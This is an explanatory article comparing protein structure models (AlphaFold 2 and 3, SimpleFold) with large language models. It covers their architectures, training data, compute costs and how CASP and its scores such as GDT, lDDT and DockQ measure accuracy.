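The pair table can contain contradictions. If residues A and B are 5 Å apart and B and C are 6 Å apart, then by the triangle inequality A and C must be between 1 and 11 Å apart. If the table implies 20 Å for A and C, no arrangement of the three residues in space can match it.

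To revise the pair (i, j), the network therefore uses the other two sides of every triangle that contains it:

zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + Σₖ aᵢₖ ⊙ bⱼₖ

Here zᵢⱼ is the vector for the pair, a and b are vectors computed from the pair table, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The sum runs over every possible third residue k. Since the table has separate cells for (i, k) and (k, i), a second update does the same with the indices reversed. Two rounds of triangle attention follow, in which the cell for (i, j) draws on the cells for (i, k), and the cell for (j, k) adds a term to the attention score.

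None of these steps forces the distances to satisfy the inequality. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper before publication and whose laboratory later built OpenFold 3, writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that many groups, including his own, had tried to impose such constraints mathematically. DeepMind instead designed the network to pass information between the pairs that constrain one another, and the network learned during training how to use that information.

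DeepMind first developed the multiplication step as a less compute-intensive replacement for triangle attention. Jumper and colleagues found that a network with either one alone could predict accurate structures, but using both worked better.

### From tables to atoms

The second stage of AlphaFold 2, the structure module, takes as input the pair table and the first row of the alignment table. That row represents the protein whose structure the user wants, and it holds one vector for each residue, already processed by the first stage.

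The structure module treats each residue's backbone as a rigid triangle that can move independently of its neighbours. Jumper and colleagues call this a "residue gas". All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. In each of eight rounds, the network updates the residue vectors by attention, then uses them to calculate a small rotation and shift for every triangle. All eight rounds use the same parameters. Small networks also predict the angles of the side chains.

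In this stage, each residue is a triangle that can move independently of its neighbours, so the network can correct every part of the protein at once. If the chain had to stay intact, turning one residue would move every residue after it, and the network would have to compensate elsewhere. The violation term in the loss discourages breaks in the chain, and a separate clean-up step closes any that remain.

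The attention used here is called invariant point attention. Besides the usual query and key, each residue has several query points and key points, which are positions in its own local frame. The score for residues i and j is

scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + bᵢⱼ − (w / 2) · Σₚ ‖Tᵢ(qᵢₚ) − Tⱼ(kⱼₚ)‖²

bᵢⱼ comes from the pair table, Tᵢ converts a point from residue i's local frame to shared coordinates, and w is a learned weight. The last term lowers the score when the points are far apart. With w = 0.1 and one point per residue, a gap of 1 Å lowers the score by 0.05. A gap of 10 Å lowers it by 5, so the residue gets about 1/150 of the attention weight of an otherwise equal residue with no gap.

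This makes it easy for a residue to draw on its neighbours in space, even those far away along the chain. The points could also pick out a particular arrangement of residues. Some enzymes, for example, work only when three residues sit in exactly the right positions around a reaction. AlQuraishi speculates that the network could place one residue's query points where the other two should be, so that only residues in those places would score well.

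Rotating the whole protein moves all the points together, so the distances between them and the attention scores stay the same. The network also calculates each residue's movement in that residue's own frame, so if all the triangles start out rotated by 90 degrees, the finished structure is rotated by 90 degrees and otherwise identical. Without this property, called equivariance, a network has to learn from examples that a rotated protein is still the same protein. A later section discusses whether building in such geometry counts as building in physics.

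### Recycling

After the structure module finishes, AlphaFold 2 feeds its results back into the start of the network and runs the whole network again with the same parameters. This process, called recycling, repeats up to three times.

To see how a predicted structure develops through the network, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 Evoformer blocks, leaving the blocks unchanged. Four passes through the blocks gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein of 408 residues, the structure was nearly final within the first few blocks. ORF8, a coronavirus protein of only 106 residues, was much harder, and the network rearranged the protein's helices and sheets through almost its full depth before it reached a good structure.

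### What happens when parts are missing

In an ablation, engineers remove part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Jumper and colleagues ran ablations on 87 protein domains from CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test of structure prediction, and on 2,261 newer protein chains from the Protein Data Bank (PDB). They concluded that many mechanisms contribute to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

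Invariant point attention mattered less than experts had expected. According to AlQuraishi, accuracy hardly changed when DeepMind removed either invariant point attention or recycling, but fell considerably when it removed both. A reader of his post thought the loss from removing recycling alone looked larger than that. The two are partly interchangeable because both refine a structure that the network has already drafted. AlQuraishi still considers invariant point attention impressive, since its eight rounds take little compute and can replace three more passes through 48 blocks.

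The network also worked without invariant point attention, even though it then had to produce coordinates directly from the residue vectors, with no built-in treatment of rotation. AlQuraishi had thought this method too crude to succeed.

DeepMind also varied the alignments and measured the effect with GDT, a score from 0 to 100 for how much of a structure is in the right place. Removing its largest sequence database lowered the score by 0.4 points on average, and removing a database of sequences from environmental samples lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. The two databases overlap, so either can usually replace the other, and the large drops occur when too few related sequences remain.

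*Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction* describes a later test on 154 proteins, in which researchers switched off attention operations and recycling in trained networks. Column attention mattered most. Skipping triangle attention made almost no difference for most proteins, which fits DeepMind's finding that a network can work with only the multiplication step. However, switching off part of a trained network is a different test from training a network without that part, because a network trained without it can learn to compensate.

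### The layers of a language model

Google's original transformer, built for translation, had an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to generate the translation. OpenAI's GPT models and most later LLMs kept only the decoder, so they are called decoder-only transformers.

The network first looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a learned table. GPT-3's table has 50,257 tokens with 12,288 numbers each. Many current models then mark each token's position in the text by rotating its queries and keys through angles that depend on that position.

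Next comes a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts, and the network adds the output of each part to the token's vector instead of replacing the vector. The first part is causal self-attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens:

outputᵢ = Σ_{j ≤ i} aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Attention in a large language model lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In "The protein unfolded because it was too hot", the word "it" can draw on "protein" but not on "hot". Training requires this restriction because the network predicts the next token at every position at once, and it could otherwise copy the answers from the text ahead. AlphaFold 2 doesn't need the restriction because a protein's whole sequence is known from the start, so residues 11 and 34, for example, can draw on each other.

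The second part is a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately:

FF(x) = W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and f is a simple fixed function. In GPT-3, W₁ expands the vector from 12,288 numbers to 49,152, and W₂ reduces it back to 12,288.

After the last layer, the language model multiplies the final token's vector by another table of weights to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. AlphaFold 2 ends similarly, computing each residue's position from a single vector for that residue.

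Nearly all of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are in its 96 layers. In each layer, attention uses about 4D² parameters and the feed-forward network about 8D², where D is the length of the model's vectors. With D = 12,288, each layer has about 1.81 billion parameters, and all 96 layers have about 174 billion. Two-thirds of these parameters are in the feed-forward networks.

Many newer models replace most of these feed-forward networks with a mixture of experts. Each mixture contains many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released with public weights in December 2024, has 256 of these experts in most layers. Each token goes through eight of them, plus one more that every token uses. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only some of them for each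 token.

### Size and cost

AlphaFold 2 is tiny by the standards of language models. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts AlphaFold 2 at about 95 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a trillion by July 2025.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 95 million | Does not apply |
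| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |

AlphaFold 2 uses far more computation per parameter than a large language model. For a protein of 400 residues, the pair table has 160,000 cells, and a triangle update combines each cell with 400 possible third residues, giving 400³ = 64 million triples. In a language model, causal attention over 400 tokens compares 400 × 401 / 2 = 80,200 pairs, about 800 times fewer. Doubling the length multiplies the number of triples by eight and the number of pairs by about four.

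These counts are for a single operation, and most of an LLM's work on a short text lies outside attention, so total arithmetic is a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues estimate that one AlphaFold 2 pass over 256 residues takes 30.9 trillion arithmetic operations (FLOPs). An LLM needs roughly two FLOPs, one multiplication and one addition, for each parameter it uses on a token, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about 19 trillion for 256 tokens. AlphaFold 2 therefore does more arithmetic at this length, even though DeepSeek-V3 has about 7,000 times as many parameters.

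Memory also limits AlphaFold 2. Ahn and Kim calculate that a single copy of the pair table for 1,000 residues takes about 512 megabytes, and the network needs much more memory than that. Jumper and colleagues report that a prediction on one graphics processor took 1.1 minutes for 384 residues and 2.1 hours for 2,500, which is about 115 times as long for a protein 6.5 times the length.

An LLM also needs more computation as the text gets longer, but its software can store each token's keys and values in every layer and reuse them. At token 401, the network calculates one new query per head and compares it with 401 keys, without repeating the comparisons among the first 400 tokens.

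### AlphaFold 3 moves toward a general design

The Evoformer and invariant point attention make AlphaFold 2 look very different from an LLM. DeepMind removed or reduced much of this specialized architecture in AlphaFold 3.

AlphaFold 3 replaces the Evoformer with four blocks that process the alignment, followed by 48 blocks that Abramson and colleagues call the Pairformer. The Pairformer keeps the pair table and the triangle updates, but it has a single vector per token instead of the alignment table. Information from the alignment can therefore reach it only through the pair table.

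In AlphaFold 3, a diffusion transformer replaces the structure module. It takes noisy atom coordinates, processes the atoms in small neighbourhoods, combines them into tokens, and runs a 24-block transformer over the tokens. Then it returns to individual atoms to estimate their positions without the noise. The pair table adds a term to the attention scores, as in AlphaFold 2. But the new module has no residue triangles or local frames, and its design does not guarantee equivariance. During training, DeepMind rotated and shifted the structures at random, so the network had to learn to handle every orientation.

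Part of the reason was the wider range of molecules, since drug molecules lack the standard backbone triangle of a protein residue. Drugs also make the triangle updates need more computation, because each atom of a drug counts as a separate token. Adding a drug of 35 atoms to a protein of 400 residues raises the number of triples from 64 million to 82 million.

AlphaFold 3 is still a specialised network because it keeps the pair table and triangle updates. Wang and colleagues tested whether a structure model needs those parts.

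### SimpleFold

SimpleFold, which Wang and colleagues built at Apple, consists of standard transformer blocks similar to those in image generators. It has no alignment, pair table, triangle updates or equivariant layers. Its versions range from 94 million to 2.86 billion parameters. Like AlphaFold 3, it starts from random atom positions and learns to handle rotation from randomly rotated examples.

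Its training method, flow matching, is closely related to diffusion. The training program mixes a real structure x with random noise ε:

xₜ = t · x + (1 − t) · ε

The input is pure noise at t = 0 and the true structure at t = 1. The network is trained to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the structure x. If an atom's noise position is 2 and its true position is 10 along one axis, the halfway point is 6 and the correct prediction is 10 − 2 = 8. A second loss term compares distances between nearby atoms. To predict a structure, SimpleFold starts from noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps, 500 by default.

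SimpleFold still depends on other models. It gets its information about the sequence from ESM2, a protein language model with 3 billion parameters that learned by filling in hidden amino acids. SimpleFold's training data included about 160,000 experimental structures, and its largest version also used roughly 8.9 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, an earlier structure model that also gets its input from ESM2. Some of what SimpleFold learned may therefore come indirectly from AlphaFold 2's specialised design.

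Wang and colleagues compared the models using the TM-score, which measures how well two overall shapes match on a scale from 0 to 1. On 183 structures from CAMEO, a continuous test that uses newly released structures, the largest SimpleFold model averaged 0.837, compared with 0.863 for AlphaFold 2. On 70 harder proteins from CASP14, it averaged 0.720, compared with 0.845 for AlphaFold 2. Wang and colleagues call these results "competitive", which is fair for CAMEO but generous for CASP14.

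The paper attributes AlphaFold 2's strong result on CASP14 partly to templates, but according to its appendix, AlphaFold 2 ran without any. The alignments are a more likely explanation, because AlphaFold 2's advantage disappears when there are no related sequences to align. On 62 artificially designed proteins, which have no evolutionary history, SimpleFold did slightly better, scoring 0.852 against 0.831. On 77 natural proteins with no known relatives, the two were almost level at 0.433 and 0.430, both poor scores.

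SimpleFold also saves less computation than a comparison of single passes would suggest. One pass of the largest version over 256 residues takes 1.4 trillion FLOPs, against AlphaFold 2's 30.9 trillion, but a full prediction takes hundreds of passes. On the same processor, AlphaFold 2 needed 8 seconds for a protein of this length, while SimpleFold needed 37 seconds with 500 steps and 16 seconds with 200. In tests of a smaller version, accuracy was only slightly lower with 200 steps. For 1,024 residues, SimpleFold with 200 steps was faster than AlphaFold 2, at 45 seconds against 112, because its computation grows more slowly with length.

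### How much of the difference is architecture

The results in *SimpleFold* give a rough idea of which features matter for accuracy. In each row of this table, one feature changes while much of the rest stays similar. AlphaFlow is AlphaFold 2 trained further to generate structures by flow matching.

| What changes | Models | TM-score on CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model replaces the alignment | AlphaFold 2 → ESMFold | 0.845 → 0.701 |
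| The objective becomes generating structures | AlphaFold 2 → AlphaFlow | 0.845 → 0.740 |
| Predicted structures join the PDB in training | SimpleFold 700M, two versions | 0.606 → 0.680 |
| The network grows | SimpleFold 100M → 1.6B | 0.611 → 0.712 |
| General transformer blocks replace the pair table and triangle updates | ESMFold → SimpleFold 700M | 0.701 → 0.680 |

Changing the architecture has the smallest effect, at 0.021. ESMFold and this version of SimpleFold are about the same size and both use ESM2, but they differ in objective and training data as well as architecture. When other researchers trained ESMFold further with flow matching, its score fell to 0.627, below SimpleFold's. With similar objectives, the specialised parts give no visible advantage on this test.

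AlphaFold 2's design may still have been necessary. RoseTTAFold, a 2021 structure model that also uses alignments, scored only 0.654 on the same proteins, so alignments alone do not explain AlphaFold 2's result. Jumper and colleagues argue that its geometric design lets the network learn far more efficiently from the limited data in the PDB. Wang and colleagues reply that such designs hard-code current ideas about protein structure, which a network could learn from enough data instead.

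The SimpleFold team trained a 687-million-parameter version of its model on the PDB alone, used the model's predictions as extra training data, and repeated the process. The model's CASP14 score rose from 0.606 to 0.649, while the version trained on predictions from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold reached 0.680. A general network can therefore learn to predict protein structures without a specialised model's predictions, though it learns better with them.

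Architecture strongly affects how much computation a model needs and how much it can learn from scarce data, but it explains little of why one model predicts protein structures and another answers questions. SimpleFold's blocks would need a causal mask, a vocabulary and a next-token loss to become a language model, but their attention and feed-forward layers could stay much the same. What the model then learned would depend on its objective and data. The Evoformer would be much harder to reuse for text, because each triangle update on a document of 100,000 tokens would involve a million billion triples of tokens.

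## Training data and computing power

When DeepMind closed AlphaFold 2's training set in 2018, laboratories had published only about 140,000 molecular structures. An LLM trains on trillions of tokens of text, which developers can collect cheaply but mostly cannot check. An LLM also needs more computing power than AlphaFold, mostly because it trains on more data.

### The Protein Data Bank

The PDB opened in 1971 with seven structures. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* gives the current total as more than 260,000, and *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research* reports that about 60,000 structural biologists have contributed. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 136,161 entries at the end of 2017 and 147,330 at the end of 2018, so the archive held about 140,000 at AlphaFold 2's cut-off in April 2018. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) gives AlphaFold 3's cut-off as 30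 September 2021, when the archive held about 182,000.

Many entries are near-repeats. Lysozyme, an egg-white enzyme that crystallises easily, has hundreds of entries, while many proteins have only one. To keep proteins with many entries from dominating training, Jumper and colleagues grouped protein chains whose sequences are at least 40% identical, then sampled each chain in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that large and small groups came up equally often. The main phase of training used about 10 million fragments of up to 256 residues, or at most 2.6 billion residues, counting repeats.

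Biocurators check each entry and standardise its names and formats before it becomes public. Laboratories submitted 20,974 structures in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. X-ray crystallography produced 53.1% of them, and electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules and needs no crystals, produced 45.3%. Curators also revise old entries. *Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis* describes an early clean-up that corrected errors and standardised the names of chemical components. A project planned for 2026 covers about 13,000 entries that contain metals. In *The right questions for AI in biological research*, Yates (2025) quotes John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, on the archive's "very high-quality gatekeeping and curation".

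However, the archive contains only what laboratories have managed to measure. Disordered proteins have no fixed shape, so they rarely form crystals, and the loose parts of a protein blur in an electron microscope. *AlphaFold prediction of structural ensembles of disordered proteins* states that AlphaFold's training set contained no disordered proteins, a slight overstatement because the set included the bound structure of 4E-BP2, which is disordered on its own. The paper reports that AlphaFold still predicts distances between residues fairly accurately in disordered proteins, and tentatively suggests that the interactions that stabilise folded proteins also act in disordered ones, but more weakly.

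A protein that moves between several shapes may appear in the archive in only one of them, because a crystal usually holds every copy of the protein in the same shape. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* explains that structure models typically predict static structures for this reason. A user can alter the alignment or try other random starting numbers, but this may not produce the protein's other shapes.

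Membrane proteins, which sit in the oily layer around a cell, are also scarce in the PDB compared with their number in nature. This gap matters because many drugs act on them. They are hard to crystallise because they tend to clump or fall apart once removed from the membrane. Electron microscopy has helped a great deal, but most of its structures came after AlphaFold 2's cut-off.

### Sequences and self-distillation

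Sequences are much easier to get than structures, because laboratories can read DNA quickly and translate it into protein sequences by computer. For the alignments, DeepMind used several public databases and one custom collection, the Big Fantastic Database. Its builders pooled 2.4 billion sequences from a standard repository and from catalogues of genes found in soil and seawater. They grouped sequences that were at least 30% identical, dropped groups with fewer than three members, and added more sequences from another database, ending up with about 66 million protein families. Most of these proteins have never been studied in a laboratory, and many sequences from environmental samples are missing one end.

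AlphaFold 2 uses these databases during training and for every new prediction. An LLM's training text affects later answers only through the model's parameters, unless the developers also give the model a search tool.

DeepMind also used sequences to make extra training examples, in a procedure called self-distillation:

1. Train a first network on the PDB.
2. Use it to predict structures for about 350,000 varied sequences, with full alignments.
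3. Keep the predictions that have high confidence scores.
4. Train a new network from scratch, taking 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB.

In the last step, the new network gets only part of each alignment and a fragment of each protein. It has to predict the first network's structure from less evidence, so it can't just copy the first network's method. Jumper and colleagues report that this considerably improved accuracy, although training on the PDB alone already worked well. The weak point is the confidence filter, which misses errors that the first network made confidently, so the new network learns them as if they were measurements.

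Newer structure models depend even more on predictions for their training data. *STORM* (2026), which presents a model of how strongly molecules bind, reports that the second preview version of OpenFold 3 trained on 13 million structures and Boltz-2 on 5 million. Both totals include predicted structures, and the whole PDB would make up only about 2% of OpenFold 3's total.

### What language models learn from

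LLM developers download billions of web pages and add books, scientific papers and computer code. They strip out menus and advertisements, remove duplicates, and use small classifiers to pick out better pages. Few developers publish a full list of sources, but some publish the total amount of training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on two open-weight models from DeepSeek, gives totals of 33 trillion tokens for the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 32 trillion for the smaller.

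*Motif 3* (2026), from the South Korean company Motif Technologies, reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens of general, technical, multilingual and reasoning text. About 70% comes from Nemotron, a collection that the chip company Nvidia publishes. The developers changed the mixture continuously during training, which began with 19 datasets and ended with 57. Their tokeniser fits more text into each token than most, and they estimate that any of the others they compared would turn the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens. Token totals from different developers are therefore only roughly comparable.

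DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 13,000 times the 2.6 billion residues in AlphaFold 2's main training phase. This comparison is rough because a residue comes with more information than a token. For each residue, the network also gets a column of related sequences and a measured or predicted position for each atom.

Post-training adds worked examples, human ratings and tasks that a program can check. People have to produce every rating, so there are far fewer ratings than web pages. Developers also train on text that other models wrote, and *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe that uses only such text.

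DeepSeek-V4's post-training includes a step much like AlphaFold 2's self-distillation. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using selected examples and then rewards. It then trained a single model, the student, to match the specialists, or teachers. The student writes a reply, and the loss compares its probabilities for each next token with a teacher's:

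L = Σ p_student · ln(p_student / p_teacher)

If the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.51. It falls to 0 when the probabilities match. As with AlphaFold 2, the student can learn the teacher's mistakes.

### Measurements and writing

A PDB entry is a model of a physical object that a researcher fitted to an X-ray pattern or microscope images. Parts of the fit can be wrong, but other researchers can check the atoms against the experimental data and known chemical bond lengths. LLM training text is harder to check, because a sentence can be a fact, an opinion, a joke or a line from a novel, and often nothing in the text shows which. Developers can't solve this by deleting everything false, because an LLM should be able to discuss novels, abandoned theories and conspiracy theories. They can use classifiers to favour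 pages that look reliable, but classifiers detect a reliable style more easily than whether the claims are true.

The two kinds of record also differ in who can object to their use. The PDB provides its data free of charge and without restrictions on use. Copyright generally protects an author's expression rather than facts such as the position of an atom. The 260 million predictions from Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI are also open to commercial use, under a licence that requires credit.

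Much of an LLM's training text belongs to people who never agreed to its use, and some have sued. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In a case brought by authors, a US judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but that its library of pirated copies was unlawful. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

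Measured structures accumulate slowly. The PDB took about a decade to double, from 114,295 entries in 2015 to 245,392 in 2025. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that between 2022 and 2023 the PDB grew by 6.5%, a large database of proteins from environmental DNA by 20%, and a major DNA database by 31%.

Predicted protein structures already outnumber measured ones by about a thousand to one. But if AlphaFold gets a protein's structure wrong, more AlphaFold predictions of that protein won't reveal the mistake. Prose written by LLMs has the same problem, but developers can partly avoid it in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks give the model new information about which of its attempts were right. Checking a predicted protein structure in this way requires a laboratory experiment.

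### Training computation

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to estimate how many FLOPs a training run took. The preferred way is to count them. For a transformer that trains once through its data, the usual formula is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token and D is the number of training tokens. Besides the two FLOPs per parameter for running the network, working out the gradient needs about four more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, so its pretraining took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOPs. This leaves out post-training and the comparisons between tokens in attention.

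The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time, then allow for idle capacity. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of a chip's peak speed. AlphaFold 2 trained for about 11 days on 128 TPU v3 cores, Google's AI hardware, and each core has a peak of roughly 61.5 trillion FLOPs per second. At 40% of that peak, the total is about 3 × 10^21 FLOPs.

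*FastFold* (2022), which describes faster software for training AlphaFold 2, can be used to check this estimate. The software cut the training time to 2.81 days and reached a combined speed of 6.02 quadrillion FLOPs per second in the later phase, which used the most chips. Even at that speed throughout, the total would be only 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPs. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, which is reasonable for this kind of calculation. Both are for a single network. DeepMind also trained the first network for self-distillation and five final versions, so the whole project took several times more computation.

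AlphaFold 3's training compute can be roughly estimated from OpenFold 3, an open reconstruction of it. *STORM* reports that OpenFold 3's second preview version trained for 14 days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. The paper lists each chip's peak as 1,979 trillion FLOPs per second, but an H100 reaches that only with a shortcut that skips zeros, and its ordinary peak is about half as high. If the chips averaged 40% of their ordinary peak, the run took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. AlphaFold 3's total could be several times higher or lower.

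Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, an LLM that xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's dataset to use more than 10^26 FLOPs in training.

| Model | Training FLOPs | Compared with AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | 1 |
| OpenFold 3 preview 2, as a stand-in for AlphaFold 3 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 40 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining only | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3,200 times |
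| Grok-3 | Over 10^26 | Over 33,000 times |

Compared with the OpenFold 3 estimate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 80 times as much computation and Grok-3 over 800 times as much.

AlphaFold 2 used about 1.2 trillion FLOPs per residue (its total training compute divided by 2.6 billion residues), roughly four times what DeepSeek-V4-Pro used per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total is still much larger because it processed about 13,000 times as many tokens as AlphaFold 2 did residues.

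Trends among protein models also suggest that the amount of available data determines how much computation goes into training. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models, which learn from plentiful sequences, use about ten times as much training computation as the top specialised models such as AlphaFold. Training computation has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year for the language models and 2.2-fold for the specialised models, though the second figure is very uncertain (range 1.1 to 7.4).

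Epoch AI also has a formula for the power a training run draws, counting servers and cooling as well as chips. For OpenFold 3's 256 chips at 700 watts each, it gives about 350 kilowatts, or 120 megawatt-hours over 14 days. About eleven American homes use that much electricity in a year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining would have taken about 9,400 megawatt-hours on the same chips at the same efficiency, though newer chips or less precise arithmetic could lower that considerably.

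## How success is measured

A low training loss doesn't show that a network will do well on proteins or questions that were not in its training data. Biologists can test a structure model by measuring a new protein's structure and comparing it with the prediction. LLMs do so many different things that researchers need many tests, and most of these stop being useful within a few years.

### CASP, a blind test

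John Moult of the University of Maryland and Krzysztof Fidelis of the University of California, Davis, founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since 1994. They still organise it with three colleagues, and according to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*, a centre at Davis handles the data. Before CASP, researchers usually tested their programs on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that this can bias predictions toward the known answer even when researchers are careful. In *How is AI impacting science?*, Nielsen (2023) mentions claims from Johns Hopkins University in the 1990s that structure prediction was largely solved, decades before anyone could do it reliably.

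CASP participants cannot look up the structures they predict. Laboratories that are about to finish a structure give the organisers the protein's sequence and keep the structure out of papers, talks and the Protein Data Bank (PDB) until the predictions are in. The organisers publish the sequence, and research groups submit their predicted structures. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the category they judge, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers released targets from late April to the end of July, and laboratories had until 1 September to submit their measurements.

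The targets depend on what laboratories are working on, so they are not a random sample of nature. The organisers also now look for hard cases. In its 2026 call for targets, CASP told laboratories that, as a rule of thumb, a protein AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably too easy. CASP lists 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets for the whole round. Choosing hard cases is a good way to find weaknesses, but because of it, a lower average score in 2026 would not show that the methods had become worse.

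### Four ways to score a structure

The oldest measure is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between the superimposed structures:

RMSD = √( (1/N) · Σ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ*‖² )

where xᵢ is the predicted position of atom i, xᵢ* the measured one, and N the number of atoms. Squaring gives large errors a great deal of influence. Suppose 95 of a protein's 100 residues are 0.5 Å from their true positions and the other five, in a loose tail, are 20 Å away. The RMSD is 4.5 Å, which sounds like a poor prediction. Jumper and colleagues therefore report RMSD95, which leaves out the worst 5% of residues and gives 0.5 Å here. They acknowledge that this sometimes discards genuine mistakes.

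CASP's main score for single proteins is the global distance test (GDT), which counts the residues that are close enough to their true positions. Its usual version averages the percentages within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å. If 70 of 100 residues lie within 1 Å, 85 within 2 Å, 95 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å, then

GDT = (70 + 85 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 87.5

The protein with the loose tail scores 95, because its five misplaced residues lower the score by five points however far away they are. A stricter version uses limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å.

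The local distance difference test (lDDT) compares distances between atoms, so the predicted and measured structures don't need to be superimposed. For each atom, it takes the neighbours within 15 Å in the measured structure and checks whether the prediction preserves each distance to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If two atoms are 10 Å apart in the measured structure and 11.5 Å apart in the prediction, the pair passes two of the four checks and scores 0.5. The final score is the average over all pairs. A protein whose two domains are correct but joined at the wrong angle still scores well on lDDT, while its GDT drops sharply. Like any score based only on distances, lDDT is the same for a structure and its mirror image.

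DockQ scores the place where two proteins meet:

DockQ = ⅓ · [ F + 1 / (1 + (I / 1.5)²) + 1 / (1 + (L / 8.5)²) ]

In DockQ, F is the fraction of true contacts between the two proteins that the model reproduces, I is the RMSD of the residues at the interface, and L is the RMSD of the smaller protein after the assessor superimposes the larger one on its true structure. With F = 0.6, I = 1.5 Å and L = 4.25 Å, the three parts of the score are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and DockQ is their mean, 0.63. *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) uses the customary grades, in which a score of at least 0.23 is acceptable, at least 0.49 is medium and at least 0.80 is high.

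### AlphaFold's results

According to Nielsen, the winners in CASP's hardest category typically scored between 30 and 50 through the 2010s, on a scale that is roughly the percentage of residues placed correctly. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 at CASP14 in 2020. Its median backbone error across all 87 protein domains in that round was 0.96 Å (RMSD95), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best of the 146 entries. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å.

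Jumper and colleagues then checked that the result held beyond CASP. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close relative in the training set, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This is higher than the CASP error partly because they scored whole chains, where domains can be misplaced relative to each other.

Four years later, single proteins had almost stopped being a useful test. In CASP16, the 2024 round, 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 models. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found no protein whose overall fold the field had missed. Scores had barely risen since 2022, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out in between. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think most predictions now agree with experiments about as closely as experimental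 error allows. The weaker results were mostly for large proteins. Of the 21 parts of proteins for which the best model scored below 90 on GDT, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 residues.

Complexes of several proteins were harder to predict. In CASP14, only 31% of complexes had at least one successful model. In 2022, after DeepMind had released a version of AlphaFold for complexes, 90% did. But *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the 2024 complexes to high accuracy.

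Antibodies are a particular problem. An antibody and the virus protein it binds have no long shared evolutionary history, so an alignment of related sequences gives few clues to where they touch. Jang and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on both kinds of interface:

| Interfaces | Acceptable or better | Medium or better | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 274 between proteins in general | 74% | 69% | 45% |
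| 170 between antibodies and their targets | 52% | 46% | 25% |

In CASP16, the group that did best on antibody targets succeeded on over 60% of them by combining extensive sampling with a traditional docking program, which tries many ways of fitting two proteins together. There were only eight such targets, so Zhang and colleagues hesitate to call the result a breakthrough.

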